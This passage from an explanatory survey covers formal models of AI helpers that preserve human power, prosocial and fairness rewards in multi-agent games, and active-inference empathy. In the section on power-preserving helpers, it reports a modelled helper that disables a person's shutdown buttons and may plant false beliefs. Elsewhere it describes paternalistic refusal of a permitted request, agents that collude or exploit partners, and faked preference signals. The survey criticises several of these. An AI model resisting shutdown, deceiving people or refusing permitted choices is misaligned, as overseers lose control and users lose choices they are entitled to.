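If Ana can reach k goals for certain, and delay doesn't matter, this measure equals log₂ k, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ is above 1, so unreliable options count for less. In the dark hall, where she enters the wrong one of two rooms one time in ten, she has log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits, with ζ at 2, the value the paper favours.

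The axioms determine this formula almost completely. Power must be a function of a sum over goals if the goals' labels don't matter, unreachable goals add nothing, more capability always helps, and comparisons ignore goals that are equally attainable on both sides. Preferring reliable options makes each term curve upwards. If delaying every goal equally never reverses a comparison, each term must be a power of C. The logarithm follows if power in two unconnected situations must add up.

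The next formula combines everyone's individual power into a present total:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{\text{people}} 2^{-\xi I}$$

The parameter ξ can be any positive number, and a higher value gives more protection to the least powerful. This form follows from five assumptions and either of two fairness axioms. The assumptions are that everyone counts alike, more power for anyone raises the total, people whose power is unchanged don't affect comparisons, adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing, and equal delays never reverse a comparison. Under the first fairness axiom, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Under the second, no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started out equally powerful. The outer logarithm then follows from requiring that power in unconnected situations add up for a person living alone.

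The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, so each person with k certain options adds 1/k to the sum inside the logarithm. The table applies this to Ana and Ben.

| | Ana's power | Ben's power | Plain sum | Fair total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, box left alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hall, box pushed | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | −0.42 |
| Large house, box left alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Large house, box pushed | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.04 |

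In the large house, the sum inside the logarithm rises from 1/8 + 1/2 to 1/32 + 1. Even with a million rooms for Ana, the fair total would stay below zero, so the helper leaves the box alone.

Ben is less protected when more people benefit from shutting him in. Suppose Ana and a flatmate each have two rooms, and pushing the box would give each of them five. The sum inside the logarithm falls from 3/2 to 7/5, so the fair total rises and the helper shuts Ben in. The 2026 paper proves that gains to k people who start with 1 bit each can't outweigh one person's loss of his last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. A designer therefore has to consider the number of people when setting ξ. The paper acknowledges that its aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defends it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

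Adding anyone with limited power lowers the total, which is a less welcome consequence. If Ana lives alone with 1 bit of power, the total is 1, but it falls to 0 if Ben moves in with 1 bit of his own. A helper that counted only the people present would therefore score higher if Ben moved out. The paper acknowledges that questions of population ethics would arise on a large scale.

### Power over time

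The helper also has to consider what happens later. Its long-term score is

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma_r^{\,t}\; 2^{-\eta P_t}\Big)^{\rho}$$

where P_t is the present total t steps from now and γ_r makes later steps count for less. The parameter η penalises totals that vary over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With both at 1 and no discounting, a total of 2 bits at two moments in a row gives a score of 1, while 1 bit followed by 3 gives only 0.68. The axioms don't force this aversion. For both time and uncertainty, they also allow forms that are indifferent to variation or prefer it, and the paper chooses the averse ones.

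The helper then chooses actions by a softmax rule, with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term score. If β is 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely. The helper doesn't maximise fully because, according to the paper, the formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could push those to undesirable extremes.

In an appendix, the 2026 paper suggests using the total as a limit. A helper could serve Ana's goals in whatever way worked best, provided the long-term total stayed at least as good as if present power continued unchanged. The helper could then focus entirely on Ana but could not shut Ben in. This might reduce the loss to the user seen in the grid experiments, but nobody has tested it there.

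### What a power-preserving helper would do

The 2026 paper contains theory and stylised cases but no trials. The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This result is encouraging, but an experiment with one person can't test a rule for sharing power among several people.

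The stylised cases suggest that the assistant should be cautious. If a person is patient and gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the assistant asks her to confirm once before it obeys. It also benefits from committing in advance to how it will respond to orders, because she can then plan accordingly.

By the same reasoning, the helper has a motive to protect itself, because people can do more with its help. In one model, a person has buttons to pause or destroy the helper, and the helper decides which buttons work. It usually disables only the destroy button, but it may disable both if it is very useful to her or expects her to pause it often. The helper might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make them coordinate worse. The paper says it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises aggregate power. That is a weak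 defence, because the paper also says its measure is probably incomplete.

### Options nobody wants

All these measures assume that more options are better, but some options are worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which a helper must choose between two ways of assisting someone with four possible goals. It can let her reach any of them, or it can block all four and give her a board of seven useless switches. She can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. If she can pursue the goals instead, she can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or reach none. That allows only 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits, so a helper that maximises channel capacity gives her the switches.

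Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if she ignores the switches, but it doesn't measure whether she gets the outcome she wants. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and someone has swapped their wiring so that "kitchen" leads to the study. Ana trusts the labels and always ends up in the wrong room. An observer can still tell from the room which button she pressed, so her effective empowerment is still 1 bit. The paper proves a similar result, in which the outcome reveals just as much about a person's goal even though her chance of attaining it falls to zero.

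Capability handles both cases correctly because it measures whether Ana would get what she was trying to get. But it depends on the list of goals. If a designer listed "the garden by the left path" and "the garden by the right path" as separate goals, moving the box would double her options instead of raising them from two to three. The 2026 paper notes this risk and suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The designer would then no longer choose the goals, but every arrangement of the useless switches would count as something worth being able to bring about.

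Having more options can also be a burden. Suppose Ana is eight times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. She succeeds 80% of the time with three options but only 30% with twenty. At ζ = 2, her individual power is 0.94 bits with three options, peaks at 1.19 with seven, and falls to 0.81 with twenty. The helper would therefore offer her about seven. The formula accounts for her mistakes but not for the time or worry that choosing takes, so the helper would offer unlimited options to a person who never chose wrongly.

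### Options that harm

The 2026 paper expects its helper to weigh the extra power that a dangerous option gives someone now against the power she may lose later. The helper would give her the means to harm herself only if it thought she would most probably not do so, and it would be even less willing to give her the means to harm others.

In the whisky example, suppose Ana has ten things she could do this evening, and the bottle adds an eleventh. A relapse would leave her with only five for the next 30 evenings. With the parameters at 1 and no discounting, the helper minimizes the expected sum of 1/(number of options) over the evenings. The bottle lowers tonight's term from 1/10 to 1/11, or by about 0.009. A relapse adds 30 × (1/5 − 1/10) = 3 to the sum. The helper therefore refuses if the chance of a relapse is above about 0.3%.

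That threshold would lead the helper to refuse whisky to many people who could drink it safely, so a helper that protects options can be as paternalistic as one that protects health. One option among ten adds little, so almost any risk to the others outweighs it, however much Ana wants it. If the bottle stayed available on all 30 evenings, the threshold would be about 9%, so the answer also depends heavily on how the designer describes the choice.

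A measure that rewards keeping people's options open may also put too little value on using them. Money in the bank keeps many possibilities open, and spending it on a holiday closes most of them. But people save so that they can eventually spend, and such a measure has trouble representing when spending is better.

### Which options are worth having?

The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, offers a reply to these objections. It judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Neither eats, but the one who fasts could have eaten. On this view, Ben loses something when the box shuts him in, even if he would have stayed at his desk all evening. Effective empowerment would not count that loss, because he never tries the door.

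The approach doesn't treat all options as equal, however. Sen focuses on what people have reason to value, and Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health, friendship and political participation. The useless switches don't expand any capability on that list. The whisky is less clear, since refusing it to Ana may protect her health but override her control over her own life, which the list also protects.

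Somebody therefore has to decide which options count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes its idea of power from Sen but tries to avoid this judgement by counting any condition a person might desire. It notes that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, and that a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one. Counting any desirable condition makes the objective easier to compute, but it gives up the judgement about which options count, which is how the capability approach answers the objection.

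The paper also suggests a compromise, in which the helper weights each possible goal by the probability that the person has it and updates those probabilities as it learns more about her. The switches would then count for almost nothing, without anyone having to list the worthwhile options. But, as with effective empowerment, the garden would count for little if Ana had given up on it, and the whisky would count for most on the evenings when she was most likely to ask for it.

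## Does rewarding agents for each other's success make them cooperate?

An agent can also learn to act for others without inferring their goals or measuring their options, if its training reward rises when they do well. Such a prosocial reward puts the altruistic weight into the training signal:

$$\text{reward}_i = r_i + a\,r_j$$

Here r_i is what agent i earns and r_j is what its partner earns. The partner's score represents everything the partner might want. Researchers have tried such rewards mostly in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. They have also tried them in games where everyone would gain by working together but going first is risky.

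### One bonus, two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard social dilemma. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent defects, because that earns it 2 more if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects. When both do this, each gets 1 instead of 3. Now let the agent give its partner's payoff a weight of a, and let it expect cooperation with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p + a(5 − 2p) and defecting is worth 1 + 4p + a(1 − p), so the agent cooperates when

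$$a > \frac{p+1}{4-p}$$

An agent that is sure its partner will defect cooperates if its weight on the partner's payoff is above 0.25. If it is sure its partner will cooperate, the threshold is 0.67. The thresholds differ because an agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and the partner gains 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the partner gains only 3. So an agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Two such agents tend to settle where one cooperates and the other defects, for a total payoff of 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both cooperated. Each agent cooperates regardless of what it expects only if its weight is above 0.67.

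In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, cooperation is already in each agent's interest if the other cooperates too. Say that two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes alone gets 0, and anyone who forages gets 3. A selfish agent hunts only if 4p is more than 3, so it must be at least 75% sure of its partner. With a weight of a, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{3}{4(1+a)}$$

An agent that counts both rewards equally needs to be only 37.5% sure.

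This can help even if only one of the two agents has the bonus. Suppose each starts out 65% sure that the other will hunt, and after every round its confidence moves a fifth of the way towards 100% if the other hunted, or towards 0% if the other foraged. Two selfish agents both forage, see each other forage, and never hunt. If one of them has a weight of 1, it hunts alone for two rounds, and its confidence falls to 42%. Its selfish partner's confidence rises to 78%, which is enough for the partner to hunt too, so they hunt together from the third round on. The prosocial agent lost 6 in the first two rounds and gains 1 in each later one, so counting only its own payoff, it breaks even after six more rounds and is ahead after that. If both had started at 50%, the prosocial agent would have stopped hunting before its partner started.

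### What learning agents did

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved a general version of this in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. The more weight either agent gives the other's reward, the larger the set of starting beliefs from which they end up hunting together. If even one agent gives the other's reward enough weight, joint hunting is the only outcome that learning can lead to, unless the agents start out certain of what the other will do. This is because a very large weight brings the required confidence in the formula close to zero, so the agent keeps hunting until its partner learns to join in.

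In the experiments, the agents learned by trial and error. Pairs of selfish agents tended to settle on foraging when hunting alone was dangerous. Making one agent in a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although it didn't guarantee success.

With five agents, the results depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth, making that central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt, but when everyone played with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a game where the least hard-working member determined the group's success, the agents coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

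Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried small grid worlds. In one, a stag chased whichever agent was nearer, and both agents had to step on it at once to catch it. Making one agent prosocial hardly helped, because the agent being chased usually met the stag alone during its early random moves and learned to keep away. In another, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripened and gave both agents 2 points. Making one agent prosocial did help here, because the agents often reached a ripe plant by wandering randomly, and both learned that waiting earned more points. The bonus can change what an agent learns from successful cooperation only if the agent experiences it.

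They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that if the partner doesn't adapt, being prosocial only loses the agent points. They add that when an agent's actions barely affect the others, the others' scores change for reasons it can't control, so including those scores in its reward adds noise and slows learning. They advise against weighting the partner's reward above the agent's own, because the agent may then give up more than the partner gains.

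### Adding fairness

The inequity aversion formula, which penalizes an agent for being behind or ahead of its partner, can also serve as a training reward. With penalties of 0.8 per point behind and 0.6 per point ahead, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 4 = −4, much less than the 1 for defecting. The penalties turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the agent cooperates only if it is at least 83% sure that its partner will. This makes it harder to exploit than an agent with an altruistic weight. But two agents that both defect get equal payoffs, so the penalties give them no reason to change.

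Hughes and colleagues used such a reward for learning agents in 2018. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared it with a method of their own that combines concern for the partner with a preference for equality. (The paper went online in July 2026, but they prepared it for a 2022 conference, and the methods it competes with date from 2018 or earlier.) Their agents maximise

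$$\big(0.3\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + 0.7\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

where r is the total that each agent will earn from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Of three ways to divide 10 points, the agent would rather its partner had everything (worth 7) than split equally (5) or keep everything (3). At ρ = 0.2, the value they used in the main experiment, the equal split is still worth 5, but the partner having everything is worth only 1.7 and keeping everything almost nothing. The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 come from a search for the settings that worked best. They correspond to an altruistic weight of about 2.3, well beyond what Peysakhovich and Lerer thought wise.

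The main test was Cleanup, a grid world with an orchard and a river. Agents earn a point for each apple, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean the river, and cleaning earns no points. In the harder version, the cleaning tool failed half the time. Wei and colleagues trained two agents together, ten times for each method.

| Trained on | Points per time step, both agents | Equality of points (1 = equal) | Equality of work (1 = equal) | Runs in which both cleaned |
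|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Average of both scores | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Own score only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |

Agents trained on the average of both scores cleaned almost as much as the new method's agents, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples. Inequity aversion made the scores more equal mainly because the agent that didn't clean left some apples for the one that did.

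When Wei and colleagues varied the two parameters separately, more altruism produced more cleaning, while more fairness spread the work and the points more evenly without increasing total cleaning. At extreme levels of altruism, equality in both work and points collapsed. Combining altruism and fairness therefore had a benefit that neither had alone, at least in this world.

The second test, Harvest, is much weaker evidence because Wei and colleagues trained each method only once. Apples in Harvest grow back only if some are left nearby, so agents are tempted to pick too many. The new method earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the averaged score and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents rarely punish free riders, although they can in both games.

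### Paying each other

A prosocial reward requires someone to change what the agent is trained to maximize. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) kept the agents selfish but let them give away part of their own reward. In their Stag Hunt, hunting together gave a reward of 2, foraging gave 1, the loss for hunting alone varied, and a gift was worth 10. The table shows how often pairs of learners ended up hunting together, out of 1,024 runs.

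| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when the risk was high and hurt slightly when it was low, perhaps because the extra actions made the game harder to explore. Even at best, about four pairs in five failed.

Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played once, giving always leaves the giver worse off, so nobody gives in any stable outcome. Agents give only early in training, before they have learned to stop. Wang and colleagues say these gifts make hunting less risky, but it isn't clear that this explains the result. The agents choose at the same moment, so the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, and the gift can't make hunting the better choice. The effect more likely comes from how the extra actions change the agents' learning.

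In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) made the rewards one agent gives another depend on what the recipient does. These rewards can take many rounds to change the recipient's behavior, so an agent that treats giving as just another action loses reward immediately and benefits much later, if at all. Their agent, LIO, learns in two steps. Its partner plays, receives rewards from LIO and updates its policy. The partner then plays again, and LIO adjusts the rewards it gives in the direction that would have made this second round better for LIO.

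In one test of LIO, an agent must pull a lever, at a loss of 1, so that another can go through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners stayed put or rushed to the locked door. Pairs of LIO agents got close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three, with two needed at the lever, got close to 8. LIO agents also came close to the best total in a two-player version of Cleanup, with one cleaning while the other collected apples and rewarded the cleaner. In Wei and colleagues' version, this division of labour was the worse outcome, so dividing the work this way isn't in itself a sign of good cooperation.

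Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, have the agent decide whom to reward by how each partner treats it. With two agents, the share of its own reward that the agent gives away is

$$w = \frac{\text{value of what the partner did} - \text{average value of what it was expected to do}}{\text{value of its best action} - \text{value of its worst action}}$$

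where "value" means value to the giver, and the share is zero if the result is negative. Suppose the partner can help, which is worth 4 to the agent, or not help, which is worth nothing, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. If the partner helps, the agent gives away (4 − 2)/4, or half its reward. If the partner doesn't help, it gives nothing.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents trained with LASE learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, whereas ordinary learners always ended up defecting. LASE also came close to the highest possible totals in a grid-based Stag Hunt (20 points) and a snowdrift-clearing game (120). In a four-player Cleanup game, one agent did all the cleaning and the other three gave it rewards. Equality of rewards was about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward, two of which got nothing.

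Under the formula, if the agent is certain that its partner will help, the expected value is also 4, so the partner gets nothing. Kong and colleagues compare a high share to the special pleasure of getting help from someone you thought unkind. But oddly, that means the most dependable partner gets no reward, at least if the agent's predictions become good enough.

The methods also differ in what an agent must know about the others.

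| Method | What the agent must know about others |
|---|---|
| Prosocial reward, with or without fairness | Their rewards |
| Inequity aversion | Their rewards |
| Gifts | Nothing, but the game must allow transfers |
| LIO | What they see, do and earn, or estimates of these |
| LASE | What they do, from which it estimates what they see |

Yang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which an evolutionary process slowly tuned agents' extra rewards according to how other agents performed. Kong and colleagues object that such methods need direct access to other agents' rewards, which may not be available outside a simulation. Ana, for example, has no score that a robot could read.

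### A measured amount of guilt

Designers usually choose the size of a social reward by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026), Mehta and Shah tried to estimate it from human data instead. They used existing data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and reported how happy they felt. Guilt should make people feel worse about a partner's bad outcome when they made the choice themselves than when the partner made it. Mehta and Shah estimated this difference at 1.118.

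They then trained two agents to take turns choosing between a gamble and a safe payment for both. If an agent gambles and its partner gets less than the gamble's average, the agent loses the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. In a typical gamble, each player gets 15 above or below the average with equal probability, so a weight of 1.118 means an expected penalty of about 8.4. An agent that maximises its reward then gambles only if the average is at least that much higher than the safe payment.

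| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from the human data) | 46% | 18.4 |

The volunteers chose the safe option 48% of the time when a partner was involved, so the weight from the human data gave the closest match. But that weight, 1.118, is close to meaningless. Its standard error is 7.39, so the data fit a true value of −10 or +10 nearly as well, and the result is far from statistically significant (p = 0.44). The units also differ, because the volunteers' figure is in points on a happiness scale for each bad outcome, while the agents' weight multiplies an amount of payoff. Mehta and Shah call their figure a prior, not a confirmed effect. They trained each version only once and, despite describing the method as neurally grounded, didn't analyse the brain scans that came with the data.

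Measuring the weight is still a good idea. But Mehta and Shah aimed to match people's rate of safe choices, and the agents that matched it best earned the least in total. An agent that fears being responsible for a loss may deny its partner gambles the partner would gladly have taken.

### When the partner takes advantage

Selfish partners can exploit an agent with a fixed altruistic weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, any weight over 0.25 makes an agent cooperate with a partner that it knows will defect, so it gets 0 every time while the partner gets 5. Kong and colleagues show the same problem in Cleanup, where an agent trained on the group's total reward and placed among three selfish learners did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

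A LASE agent in the same position raised the group's reward by about as much, but by rewarding one of the selfish agents for cleaning while it collected apples itself. With three partners whose behavior was fixed, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that never did. This resembles Levine's rule, in which people's concern for someone depends on how altruistic that person is. Giving this way protects the agent well, but it would be a poor way to look after people who can't do anything in return, because they would get nothing however badly off they were.

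Agents can also use payments to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. This follows from its design, since it makes payments to raise its own score. Yang and colleagues say that preventing this misuse is an open problem.

### Friends at somebody else's expense

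Cooperation among agents that share rewards may be bad for everyone else. Suppose the two agents are shopkeepers, cooperating means charging a high price, and their profits are the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table. Their customers gain 10 altogether when both prices are low and 4 when both are high. Two selfish shopkeepers undercut each other and make 1 each, so the total for everyone is 12. If each gives the other's profit a weight above 0.67, both keep their prices high and make 3 each, but the customers' gain falls to 4 and the total falls to 10.

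None of the experiments above could have detected this, because everyone affected by the agents' choices was a player in the game. A designer could add the customers' payoff to the reward, but she would have to know who the customers were and measure how they were doing. This is the same problem as with Ben in his office, except that here two agents that care about each other do the harm together.

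### Would concern for others survive?

If developers or users keep the agents that earn most and discard the rest, altruistic agents might disappear. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study this with a game in which each of two players chooses an effort x and gets

$$u_i = x_i(\kappa x_j + 1 - x_i)$$

(Their version has another constant in place of the 1.) If κ is positive, each player's effort helps the other. Each player picks its effort to maximise its own payoff plus a times the other's, knowing the other's weight, and selection then favours whichever weights earn the most actual payoff. Earlier economists had shown that one weight is stable, in the sense that no other weight can do better against a population that has it:

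$$a = \frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}$$

For κ = 0.5 this is 1/3. The table shows why neither pure selfishness nor the free rider wins.

| Player's weight | Partner's weight | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.446 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.465 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.469 |

When the two types meet, the selfish player earns more than the altruist. But an altruist among selfish players earns slightly more than selfish players earn from each other, and a selfish player among altruists earns slightly less than altruists earn from each other. This happens because partners can see a player's weight. When they see that a player cares, they expect more effort from it and put in more effort themselves. If the weight were invisible, the altruist's advantage would vanish.

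The same formula gives a negative weight when κ is negative. If each player's effort harms the other, the stable players are spiteful and earn less than selfish players would.

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this leaves out players who ignore everyone's motives and always do the same thing. Among the altruists above, a player who always puts in an effort of 0.75 earns the same as they do, so nothing stops such players from spreading. If working out the best response reduces fitness even slightly, only the fixed effort that selfish players would have chosen remains stable, and concern for others does not survive.

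The contribution of DiGiovanni and colleagues is to consider many games at once. A player with fixed habits needs a separate habit for each game, whereas a player with a single weight on others' payoffs can use it in all of them. In simulations with ten players and two games, nonzero weights took over again when the penalty for each additional habit was large enough, unless the players' efforts barely affected each other. That penalty had to be at least a hundred times the penalty for calculation, and DiGiovanni and colleagues chose it to produce this result. They argue that learning and recognising many different situations could plausibly be that demanding. The population became spiteful even when most games were slightly helpful and only about a tenth were strongly harmful.

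So selection can sustain altruistic weights if others can see them and respond to them. This is a real possibility for software, whose code or record others may inspect. But when others respond to the weights they see, agents also gain by faking them. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that players often have a reason to send false signals about what they want.

### Does a shared score make an agent care?

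Training two agents on the sum of their scores gives each an altruistic weight of 1 in its reward, so a point for either agent counts the same. The reward therefore doesn't depend on how the points are divided. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on the average score ended up with one collecting nearly everything.

The reward also describes only what the agent was trained to maximize, and the policy it learned may be narrower than the reward suggests. Yang and colleagues' apple-collecting LIO agent illustrates this, although its reward was its own score. Midway through training, it gave much more reward to an agent that cleaned the river than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Later it started rewarding misses too, probably because its regular partner no longer missed, so nothing in its experience reinforced the distinction.

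An agent that learned to clean the river from a shared score could have the same kind of gap. If the apples began to make its partner ill, an agent that cared about the partner and knew the cause would stop helping the apples grow, while one that had only learned that cleaning leads to high scores would keep cleaning. Until then, nobody could have told the two agents apart by watching them.

Researchers could look for the difference by changing the partner's needs after training. Kong and colleagues' test with three partners that had fixed habits comes closest, but it varied how useful each partner was to the agent rather than what the partner needed.

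## What do active inference and homeostasis add to an account of empathy?

An agent that predicted how each of its actions would affect its partner could notice that the apples were making the partner ill and stop cleaning the river. Active inference, a theory that treats the brain as a prediction machine, describes agents that plan this way, and some researchers have used it to make another agent's outcomes count in planning. A related approach starts from homeostasis, the process that keeps conditions in a living body, such as energy and temperature, within a survivable range, and models one agent's hunger as disturbing another's internal balance.

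### Preferences written as predictions

An active inference agent has a model of how the world changes and what it would observe in each situation. It uses the model to infer its current situation and predict the results of its plans. The model also includes the agent's goals, which *Scaling active inference* (2019) describes as prior preferences, or probabilities that are high for the observations the agent wants. A robot looking for Ana's keys might assign a probability of 0.9 to seeing them and 0.1 to not seeing them, however unlikely it is to find them.

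Active inference writes a wish as a probability. A parent who tells a teenager "I expect you home by ten" does something similar. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) points out that "expectation" can mean an intention or a prediction, and that active inference relies on this ambiguity.

The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and favours plans with low scores:

$$G(\text{plan}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(o \mid s)\big]$$

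Q(o) is the probability of each observation o if the agent follows the plan, and P(o) is the probability that encodes the agent's preference for o. The first term, risk, measures how far apart these two distributions are and is zero when they match. The second term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the true state of the world, s.

Suppose the keys are equally likely to be in the kitchen or the study, and the robot considers looking in the kitchen. If the light is on, it has a 50% chance of seeing them. The gap between this and its preferred 90% gives a risk of 0.51. What it sees depends only on where the keys are, so the ambiguity is 0 and G is 0.51. If the light is off, suppose its camera reports keys half the time whether or not they are there. The risk is the same, but the ambiguity is 0.69, so G is 1.20. Under a softmax rule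 with β at 1, the robot is twice as likely to choose the lit kitchen as the dark one.

*A World unto Itself* (2019) splits the score in an equivalent way, into how well a plan's outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much information the plan would provide. The agent is therefore curious without a separate bonus for exploring. How curious it is depends on how strong the designer makes its preferences. If the robot is 90% sure that the keys are in the study, looking there scores 0, the best possible. If it is certain, looking there scores 0.11, because it has nothing to learn. So this robot would rather be slightly unsure. If the designer raises the preference for seeing the keys to 0.99, looking there scores 0.14 when the robot is 90% sure and 0.01 when it is certain, so it prefers certainty.

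### Settling on a goal together

Two agents can also use such models to infer their joint goal. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated two agents in a small maze with a red button and a blue button. The agents succeeded if they both ended up at the same button. Each agent initially assigned equal probability to red and blue as the joint goal.

Each agent treated the other's position as evidence about the goal. If one moved towards red, the other raised its probability that they were both going to red, judged going to red the better plan, and moved that way too, which strengthened the first agent's belief. After each trial, both learned whether they had succeeded. Across 100 runs, the agents' beliefs moved apart at first as they considered different goals, then converged, and from then on they almost always succeeded.

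To test whether success and failure alone could have taught the agents to coordinate, the researchers stopped them from inferring goals from positions but still told them whether they had succeeded. The success rate fell drastically, and the agents kept switching between red and blue.

The agents followed each other only while they were unsure. When the researchers made one agent certain of the other colour, the pair usually failed for one or a few trials because each pursued its own goal. In a second simulation, one agent knew the right colour and the other didn't. The direct route to either button ran through the centre of the maze, so the partner couldn't tell which button the informed agent was heading for until the last step. The informed agent could take a longer route around the edge to show its partner where it was going.

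The informed agent could succeed only if its partner came to the right button, so taking the longer route served its own goal, even though it looks considerate. The agents share a goal because the designers gave both a preference for success, which neither could achieve alone. If one agent could press the button by itself, the model would give it no reason to wait for the other.

### Adding another agent's outcomes

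Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents*, designed an agent that uses a copy of its own model to simulate another agent's point of view and can choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy. They tested it on mobile robots that had to get past each other. Compared with standard active inference, the method shortened the other robot's journey by 13.7% and left 25.8% more space between the two, but lengthened the robot's own journey by 8.2%. The robot also behaved more socially when the others were altruistic and less so when they were selfish.

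Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied a similar idea in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agent scores each action by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

The empathy parameter λ is the share of weight the agent gives to its partner's score when choosing. It is the altruistic weight a rescaled as λ = a/(1 + a), so at λ = 0.5 the partner counts as much as the agent itself. The designer sets λ, which stays fixed throughout the game.

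The payoffs were those in the earlier table, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3. Each agent predicted its partner's next move from the moves so far. Some agents could also learn what kind of partner they faced, including the partner's λ, which gave them an extra reason to choose actions that would reveal it. An agent with no randomness in its choices would cooperate if λ were above a threshold that ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on what it expected its partner to do. The table shows how often both agents cooperated over 100 rounds when they had the same λ.

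| λ of both agents | Agents that learn about their partner | Agents that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Pairs with a high λ recovered quickly after one agent defected by chance, while pairs with a low λ usually stayed in mutual defection.

In tests by Albarracin and colleagues, learning about a partner nearly doubled cooperation when both the agent and the partner had a λ of 0.4. When the partner's λ was 0.7 and the agent's was 0.4, learning raised cooperation only from 46.9% to 52.8%. They say that learning increases cooperation only modestly, which is true of the second test but not the first.

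The exact position of the boundary is also unclear. With an agent at 0.2, a partner at 0.7 and no learning, the paper reports cooperation in 49% of rounds in one analysis and 1.8% in another, possibly because the two used different default predictions of the partner. Throughout the paper, though, cooperation rises steeply over a narrow range of λ.

### Knowing and cooperating anyway

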